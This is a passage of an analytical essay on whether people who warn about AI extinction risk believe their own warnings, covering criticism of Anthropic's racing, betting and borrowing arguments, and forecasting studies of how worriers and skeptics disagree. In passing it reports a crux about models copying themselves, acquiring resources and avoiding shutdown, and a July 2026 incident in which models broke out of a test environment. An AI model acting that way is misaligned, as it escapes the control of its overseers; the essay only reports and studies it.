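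Anthropic's own conduct gives this reading some support. Two months before Coxon resigned, the company ran a commercial about asking "hard questions" that implied AI could kill everyone (Landymore, 2026, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*). Using the danger in a commercial makes it harder for the company to object when people call its warnings marketing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety" in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

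Scott Alexander argued that October that unaffiliated experts are just as worried, and that the people now running the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He points to the surveys of academic researchers, and to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both turned to warning the public in 2023. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because he has something to sell should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason.

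His evidence about Amodei goes back further. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the risk from superintelligence, in an exchange whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. He recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

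Marketing can't explain what Amodei said in 2013, when he had nothing to market. He may have since become a cynic who repeats the old lines because they sell, but nothing in his record suggests it, and the simpler explanation is that he still believes them. Alexander also thinks such a marketing plot would be very stupid. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* partly supports him, since it describes the warning as potentially complicating the share sale. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after roughly four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and so no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation.

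The political scientist Ian Bremmer objected instead to Coxon's short stay. He was surprised that anyone could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (reply reproduced in Osterhout, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, 2026). Bremmer had the length wrong and left out Coxon's time at OpenAI. A junior employee may still be a poor judge of whether AI will kill everyone, but Coxon needed much less expertise to report what his colleagues believe, and several of them confirmed his claim within a day.

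These objections don't refute Serazio's version of the charge, because he never says that anyone is lying. He allows that the risks may be real, and says the warnings help sell the product whether or not the people giving them intend it. Alexander calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false", which is right about a conspiracy but too strong for Serazio's claim. A sincere warning can raise a share price. If it does, the rise isn't evidence for or against the warning. It only means that listeners can't treat a company's willingness to say alarming things as proof of its honesty.

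Alexander's two kinds of evidence also support different claims. The worry of researchers without a company is evidence about the danger itself. It is weak for the reasons that apply to all such estimates, but these researchers don't have this particular motive. Amodei's words from 2013 are evidence about Amodei. Neither kind of evidence defends Amodei against the charge that he believes in the danger and acts wrongly. If anything, they strengthen the charge, because he said in 2017 that he feared an arms race and now runs one of the leading companies in it.

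### Believing it and building it anyway

*Current Affairs* made that charge in the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI will cause extinction, because it takes the company's belief as given and concerns what a decent person with that belief would do. It tests a principle, as the sportsman did when he asked his critics why they ate meat.

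Nate Soares, whose own estimate of the danger is far above 10%, makes the most careful case. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) describes the companies' excuse as being that they can't stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. He is not confident whether that makes it moral to build AI. He is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances. He therefore judges Anthropic by what it does about the race, not simply by its taking part.

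He also faults its candor. When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Coxon and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier, Amodei had told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That phrase covers more than extinction, so the two remarks may be compatible, but a viewer who heard only the interview would have thought Amodei much less worried than he seems to be.

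The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed, organized a statement against his company on November 18, 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The signatories include Soares, Bill McKibben, Tristan Harris and Huw Price, but also Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long doubted that AI threatens humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible.

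Such a coalition is possible because critics can agree that Anthropic's actions are inconsistent with its warning but disagree about which should change. Soares would have Anthropic act on the warning, while Verdon would presumably be happier if it dropped the warning and kept building.

The center's specific complaints, as Constantin (2026) lists them in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, are that Anthropic:

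- warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage;
- dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally when it revised its safety policy in February 2026;
- lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says Anthropic warns in public and races in private. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a leaked 2023 presentation in which the company promised investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". But much of the other evidence it cites comes from public documents. Anthropic disclosed in its filing for the share sale that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and in his September essay Amodei names Anthropic among the companies where self-improvement has begun. Anthropic may be reckless, but it is largely open about the danger and its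 own part in it.

The complaint about pausing is stronger. Amodei could say that a pause by one company achieves little when its competitors carry on. That may be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. A company can honestly change its mind, so a change of policy doesn't prove bad faith. But a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping is expensive, and listeners have reason to give less weight to its next promise.

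### Whether someone else would build it worse

Amodei replies that abstaining wouldn't prevent the danger. In the September essay he writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's plan was to build carefully and succeed commercially so that other companies would have to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the probability of disaster was never fixed but depends on who builds AI and how, and that the "how" matters enormously when many others are able to build it.

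This answers the claim that he can't believe his own warning. Someone who thought AI might kill everyone, but that others were sure to build it anyway, could join in to make it safer. Whether he is right to join depends on how his company affects the total risk.

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that if Anthropic closed tomorrow, there would be a 95% chance that somebody else would build superintelligence, and a 20% chance of disaster if they did. The total risk without Anthropic would be 19%. If Anthropic's example makes everyone more careful and lowers the risk to 15%, it does good by staying, even though 15% is appalling. But if its presence also speeds up the race, so that companies skip tests they would otherwise have run and the risk rises to 22%, it should close. A company can be safer than its competitors and still increase the total risk by making them less careful.

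One former employee thinks something like this has happened. Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team there, wrote *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) about three months after leaving. He believes the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He credits the company with real sacrifices since the summer, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But he finds its overall effect hard to justify. He says it sped up the race by pushing the frontier, helped Chinese developers who train their models on its output, and added to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement.

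Zarkesh also describes how the reply can corrupt the people who rely on it. Anthropic's case for staying ahead rests on not trusting anyone else to lead, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors. The more charitable they become about OpenAI, the harder it is to defend their own work. Zarkesh says he didn't appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Thompson (2026) had made a similar point from outside the company that June, writing in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that its belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively.

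The same reply is also available to every other company. If five developers each go ahead because the other four would be less careful, at least four of them are mistaken, and together they create the race that each gives as its excuse. Anthropic may be the one that is right, but outsiders should give its reply little credit until the company supports it with evidence.

Soares's standard, doing everything possible to change the circumstances, is a reasonable place to start when judging a company's sincerity. The evaluators and the delayed training run count in Anthropic's favor, and the delay counts for more because it is costly. The call for a coordinated slowdown is weaker evidence, since Amodei points out that coordination would allow more time without sacrificing commercial advantage. The lobbying matters most. If competition forces a worried company to build, a law that binds all the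 competitors would remove that pressure, so a company that works to weaken such laws undermines its own defense. Anthropic could still answer that the bills it opposed were bad ones. Amodei says it has always supported "well-considered" regulation, and judging whether each bill fit that description requires reading it.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) infers that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research before going further. This plan would make its racing consistent with its warnings. CA23 grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But if current trends continue, CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, a very short time to solve a problem that, according to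 Hubinger, Anthropic still has no plan for.

Other critics would reject even a good plan from this source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Amodei's company is winning the race and has been telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and Karpf wants people to take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. This is a conflict-of-interest argument, the kind that keeps judges out of cases involving their relatives, and it applies even if he is honest. The company has suffered consequences, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes it as losing allies that helped to make it.

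Part of the quarrel is about probabilities. One of Anthropic's critics, arguing online with one of its defenders, suspected that their real disagreement came from their different estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, or p(doom). Someone like Soares thinks superintelligence built by anybody under present conditions will almost certainly kill everyone. On that view, a careful builder might lower the risk from 97% to 95%, and only stopping would help much. Someone who thinks a careless builder would create a 20% risk and a careful one 10% can see much good in being the careful builder. These two people would judge the same company differently even if they agreed about every fact in its record.

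### Shorting the market

The charge is also made against individuals. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict doom whether they are short the market, meaning that they have borrowed shares and sold them, expecting to buy them back later at a lower price. The implication is that if they really thought the world might be about to end, they would bet on it.

A bet against the stock market helps someone who expects extinction only if prices crash early enough for them to spend the winnings. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to extinction within ten years, and that prices would crash early enough in one out of ten such cases. The chance of a useful payout is then 1%. In the other cases the person dies before they can benefit, or lives on and probably loses money, perhaps a great deal of it if AI goes well and makes companies rich. Someone who fully believes the warning should therefore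 refuse the bet, as should someone who doesn't believe it at all, so we can learn almost nothing from a refusal about whether a person believes the warning.

Cowen's challenge has more force if the disaster would come slowly. Investors might then become alarmed years in advance, and a believer could expect to be paid while money was still useful. But this requires a further belief about how the disaster would unfold, which people who expect an AI to strike without warning don't hold.

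A bet on the end of the world works better if the person who expects it gets the money first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. That amounts to borrowing for thirteen years at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who didn't mind when he spent the money would expect to gain only if he put the chance of AI ending the world in that time above 50%. The stakes were tiny, but the bet was well designed because each man stood to gain if his own view was correct.

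An ordinary loan does the same thing. If a borrower spends the money now, and owes nothing if everyone is dead, then a ten-year loan at a yearly interest rate r (after inflation) pays on average when

(1 − p) × (1 + r)¹⁰ < 1

where p is the borrower's credence in extinction within the ten years. The table gives the highest rate worth paying for someone who cares equally about spending now and spending later.

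| Credence in extinction within ten years | Highest interest rate worth paying, after inflation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 17.5% |

A person with Hubinger's estimate has little reason to borrow, because most banks charge more than 1.1% above inflation. The same person has almost as much reason as anyone to keep a pension, since the estimate leaves a 90% chance that AI will not kill them within ten years. The charge "If you believed it, you would stop saving" therefore fails against someone who puts the risk at 10%, though it is a fair question for someone who puts it at 80%.

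Borrowing heavily and spending early is good evidence that people believe their own warnings about extinction, but not doing so is poor evidence that they don't. Suppose that 30% of people who sincerely give extinction a 50% chance within ten years would borrow and spend this way, compared with 5% of people who only say they believe it. The other sincere people might fear being wrong and in debt, or prefer to spend what they have on preventing the disaster. A listener who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the speaker is sincere should go up to about 0.86 on seeing the borrowing, but only down to about 0.42 on seeing none.

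Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to whole economies, starting with an essay in January 2023. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer soon. Either way they save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. A standard formula in economics puts the two together:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ (rho) is ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ is the same parameter as in Jones's model. Chow and colleagues found that countries where forecasters expected faster growth tended to have higher rates. Since long-term rates were low, they concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI in the next thirty years, whether it went well or badly.

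Low interest rates in early 2023 are good evidence that investors didn't expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they put the chance of extinction below Hubinger's 10%. With an impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year, so it would raise the rate only to about 4%, a change that many other causes could hide. Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% would raise it to 11%, a change too large to miss.

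They are also evidence about investors, most of whom had never warned anybody about AI. People who do warn can say without contradiction that the market is wrong. If they are confident of that, they could sell long-term bonds short, a bet that pays as soon as other investors come to agree and rates rise, before any catastrophe. That bet would reveal more about their beliefs than the one on share prices. But few people trade bonds for any reason, so not making the bet is again weak evidence that they doubt their own warnings.

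The actions of people who gave up money to deliver the warning are easier to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Such a sacrifice means less if the person is sure the world will end before they can spend the money. But for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10%, the shares are still worth about nine-tenths of what they would be worth to anyone else, so giving them up is expensive. Hubinger, whose estimate is similar, stayed at Anthropic, where he works on preventing the disaster.

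## Forecasting studies of where the two sides disagree

Most charges of inconsistency are wrong if AI worriers and AI skeptics assign different probabilities to an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict events, has measured this difference repeatedly since 2022. It has also tested whether the difference shrinks when the two sides have to explain their views to each other.

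### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The experts included AI researchers, biologists and people who study existential risk in general. The superforecasters had earned their records mostly on political questions that resolved within two years, so those records are weaker evidence of skill at predicting the year 2100.

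*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organizers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Most people spent dozens of hours on it. The institute couldn't reward correct forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. Instead, it offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted other participants' answers.

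The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results, and readers who discussed it quoted the figures for nuclear war. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. AI experts gave the figures for AI, and nuclear experts gave those for nuclear war.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
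|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The institute says the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the last column shows that superforecasters discounted the AI and nuclear experts' extinction estimates by about the same factor. If they had held AI to a double standard of proof, they should have discounted the AI experts much more heavily. The comparison is rough, because only about 30 AI experts answered, but it suggests that experts are more alarmed than generalists about whatever they study.

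Hardly anyone changed their mind. Former participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format. One said that his teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous users, and that he often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Also, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a charity movement whose members often worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed to the end may therefore have been more worried than experts in general.

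The format of the questions may also have affected the answers. In the institute's own survey of the public, estimates were a million times lower when people answered "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage, which is the drop Grace discusses. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, since many experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be a factor of a thousand.

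### Whether people who fear AI also fear other disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who gave higher probabilities for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological threats and nuclear war. This counts against a charge made by critics in the *Washington Post*, whom Price quotes, that AI worriers obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". If the charge were true of these participants, those with the highest estimates for AI should have had ordinary or low estimates for everything else.

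A skeptic who asks a worrier "What about nuclear war?" probably gives nuclear war a lower chance of killing everyone than the worrier does.

The correlation may only mean that some people are gloomy or give higher numbers on every question. That wouldn't support the charge of selective neglect, since a person who is gloomy about everything isn't being selective. A better objection is that a probability doesn't measure attention. A researcher could put extinction from nuclear war at 1% and never spend any time on it, and a critic who cares about how people use their time will want to know why. The correlation also doesn't cover climate change, the subject of the most common version of the charge.

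The superforecasters rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. The gap between AI and nuclear war is far smaller than Ord's factor of a hundred. But the ranking is still awkward for a skeptic who makes the charge, because anyone who used these estimates to rank dangers by the chance of extinction would put AI first.

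### Eleven worriers and eleven skeptics

Some readers of the results thought the superforecasters had never understood the case for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some support for this kind of explanation. In its survey, the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Other readers thought the worried experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

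The institute tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024. The researchers chose 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. They also chose 11 worriers whom they expected to put it above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The important result is whether the gap between the groups closed, since its initial size reflects how the participants were chosen and is little evidence about skeptics and worriers in general.

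The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worriers spent 31. The skeptics read a long series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind. Pairs of opponents held about 35 moderated video calls of an hour each. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

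| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worriers | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussions caused little of even this small change in estimates. Six worriers lowered theirs, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

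Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either. At the end, members of each group could list the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the skeptics' summaries left out the worriers' argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This was the reverse of the skeptics' own favorite argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

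This omission can change the estimate greatly. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each with an even chance of being met. The probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five, and about 97% if survival does. Two people could agree about every condition and differ only on what happens if some of them fail.

The disagreement might also have been about whether anyone would survive, if the skeptics expected a terrible disaster that left a few people alive in remote places. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median skeptic said 1% and the median worrier 32%, so the groups were closer but still far apart.

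### Evidence that would narrow the gap

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Nearly all of these would be settled by 2030. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's value with a skeptic they call Blake and a worrier they call Yael, whose forecasts began 22.7 percentage points apart.

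| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| If an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 |
| If no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 |

Bad news would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. Good news would narrow it. If the outcomes are weighted by a probability of 22%, which lies between their two forecasts, the gap should shrink by about one point, or 5%. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities.

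Questions about the economy and most AI abilities had even less effect. This is partly because a consistent person with a very low estimate must expect most news to leave it very low. Their credence today has to equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, so a skeptic at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

Blake was unusually hard to persuade. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10 under Bayes' rule. Reaching the worriers' starting estimate of 25% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333. Two independent findings as strong as METR's would raise the median skeptic's estimate to about 9%.

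One of the most informative questions for the worriers was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates by 2030. If that happened, the median worrier's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. The skeptics also reported learning a good deal from whether their peers changed their minds. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expect a trusted colleague to have a good reason for changing their mind.

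### Nearer agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The median worrier put the chance of at least one of these at 40%, and the median skeptic put it at 30%.

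The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 an AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worriers gave 88%. But the two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worrier expected this to happen in 2045, and the median skeptic expected it in 2450.

That difference means the two sides disagree partly about timing. If the skeptics are right that people have four centuries, there is time to watch how AI systems behave, make mistakes and correct them, so it is reasonable to ask for a demonstration of danger before restricting anything. If the worriers are right that people have only twenty years, asking for a demonstration first is reckless, because waiting for it could use up the time they had to act.

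The two sides agree less than the 30% and 40% figures suggest, because the researchers both lengthened the period and widened the list of harms. If the skeptics' 30% were spread over the thousand years at a constant yearly rate, about 2.7% would fall before 2100. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at only 0.12%. Much of the harm they feared must therefore have been later, less severe than extinction, or both.

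The two sides also disagreed about who has the burden of proof. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers started from the fact that many other species, including large mammals on most continents, died out after humans arrived. Each group wanted strong evidence before moving away from its starting point. Neither was obviously applying a double standard, since both were doing what Bayes' rule requires of people with different priors.

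Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued over which starting point was better. One thought the burden was on the worriers to make the longer argument, because they were predicting a break with all of history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that does not convince people with good forecasting records is probably no exception. This seems right as a general caution, though their records are for short-term forecasts.

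A third reader asked whether the worriers trust many-step arguments about everything or only about AI. If they trust them only about AI, they would have a double standard of proof after all. The institute doesn't know, and lists this as a question it would like to study.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that events had settled by September 2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI ability, the experts had given the actual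 results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, the superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicts no change. Forecasters also don't always underestimate AI. Respondents to a separate survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, expected a higher score on one 2025 test than any model achieved.

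The Olympiad result favors the experts' view of AI progress, with a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. It is much weaker evidence about danger, though a worrier might argue that people who were so wrong about the Olympiad should raise their p(doom). The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected AI to surpass people at most work by 2100, and their low estimates depended on what they thought would happen afterward. The Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores are no reason to trust either side more than the other.

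Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a less charitable explanation of why nobody changed their mind. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions where events wouldn't prove them wrong for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

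This pattern is some evidence of motivated reasoning, but someone sincerely worried about AI would show much of it too. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The mistaken beliefs about other people's estimates are harder to explain this way, though spending a lot of time with like-minded people would explain them.

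### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a larger and more regular survey that questions 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, roughly once a month.

Readers caught a mistake in how the Forecasting Research Institute reported the panel's first round. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had presented answers about possible futures as probabilities, when the question had asked people to predict other people's judgments. The institute corrected the report.

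By the spring of 2026, superforecasters' predictions of how fast AI would advance had come to roughly match those of experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

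A few weeks later the panel turned to danger, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%. The institute then asked for the probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. These are the experts' medians:

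| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Neither column gives anyone's overall p(doom), and a disaster on this scale could leave billions of people alive. The 10% and the AI experts' 12% from 2022 come from different questions put to different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

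The table shows that two people who agree entirely about what AI does at each speed could still differ fivefold about the danger, because they expect different speeds. But different expectations about speed explain only part of the gap between the most divided people. At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the median worrier's estimate was about 170 times the median skeptic's.

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. Someone who expects slow progress can fairly ask why AI gets so much attention, and "because it is most of the problem" is a fair answer from someone who expects rapid progress. To settle the charge of selective neglect, these two would need to agree on how fast AI will advance.

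### The plane question with the skeptics' own numbers

People who make the comparable-odds charge usually cite a risk of 10%, which the skeptics in these studies don't accept. But few of these skeptics put the risk as low as one in a million, the lowest final estimate in the 2023 collaboration. The median skeptic's final estimate was about 1 in 830, which is 1,200 times as high.

A critic can drop the disputed 10% and ask the question again using the skeptic's own estimate, since nobody would board a plane with a 1-in-830 chance of crashing either. Several skeptics would have agreed with the critic. One told Rosenberg and colleagues, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. These two rate the danger lower than the worriers do but still want something done about it, so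 they can't be accused of accepting a risk from AI that they would refuse from an airline.

Whether skeptics can consistently want development to continue depends on what they expect to gain. In Jones's model, with γ = 2, faster economic growth alone is worth an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. The median skeptic's estimate of 0.12% and the median superforecaster's 0.38% are well below that, and the median worrier's 20% is well above it. A skeptic and a worrier could therefore share the values assumed in the model, apply the same rule, and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

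The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* has since reported some benefits the LEAP panel expects from rapid progress, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy. If everyone alive had 40 years left and gained ten more, a risk of extinction up to 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, would be acceptable under Bostrom's simplest calculation. An expert who puts the chance of a lesser catastrophe at 10% could accept that risk without contradiction if they count only people now alive and expect adults to share fully in the gain.

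All of this takes people's stated probabilities at face value, but a skeptic might say 0.12% because they want AI to go ahead, and a worrier might say 20% because they want their work to be important.

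## Experiments on motivated reasoning and what they can show

People's estimates of AI risk often suit their interests, but that doesn't show which came first. An AI safety researcher's career depends on the danger being real, but the researcher probably chose it because the danger already seemed real. An investor in AI companies would lose money if governments stopped development, but probably bought the shares because AI seemed likely to turn out well.

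To show that motive shaped an estimate, a researcher would need to know what the same person would have concluded from the same evidence if they had wanted a different answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so psychologists approximate it by giving similar groups evidence that differs only in which side it favors.

### Judging a test by its results

*Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) describes an experiment of this kind with 1,750 American adults. Participants first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that measure whether people stop to check the answer that springs to mind. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. Only 13% gave the right answer, which is five cents rather than the ten that first springs to mind.

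All participants then read that psychologists believe the test is good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. One group also read that people who accept the evidence for climate change tend to score higher, which would make them the more open-minded side, and another group read the opposite. Kahan asked participants to rate, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of these traits.

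| What participants read about the scores | Average rating, left-leaning participants | Average rating, right-leaning participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who accept climate change score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who reject climate change score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The participants had all taken the same test, yet each side rated it more highly when the results favored its own members. Neither side clearly did this more than the other. The two sides disagreed most about the test among participants who did best on the puzzles, at least when the results favored climate skeptics.

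Kahan's explanation is that one citizen's opinion about the climate has practically no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can make friends and colleagues trust that citizen less. People are therefore often better off believing what their group believes, and clever people are better at finding reasons to believe it. The same pressure could exist in the AI debate, where it might be awkward to hold a very low p(doom) at a safety institute or a very high one at a startup.

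### The objection from priors

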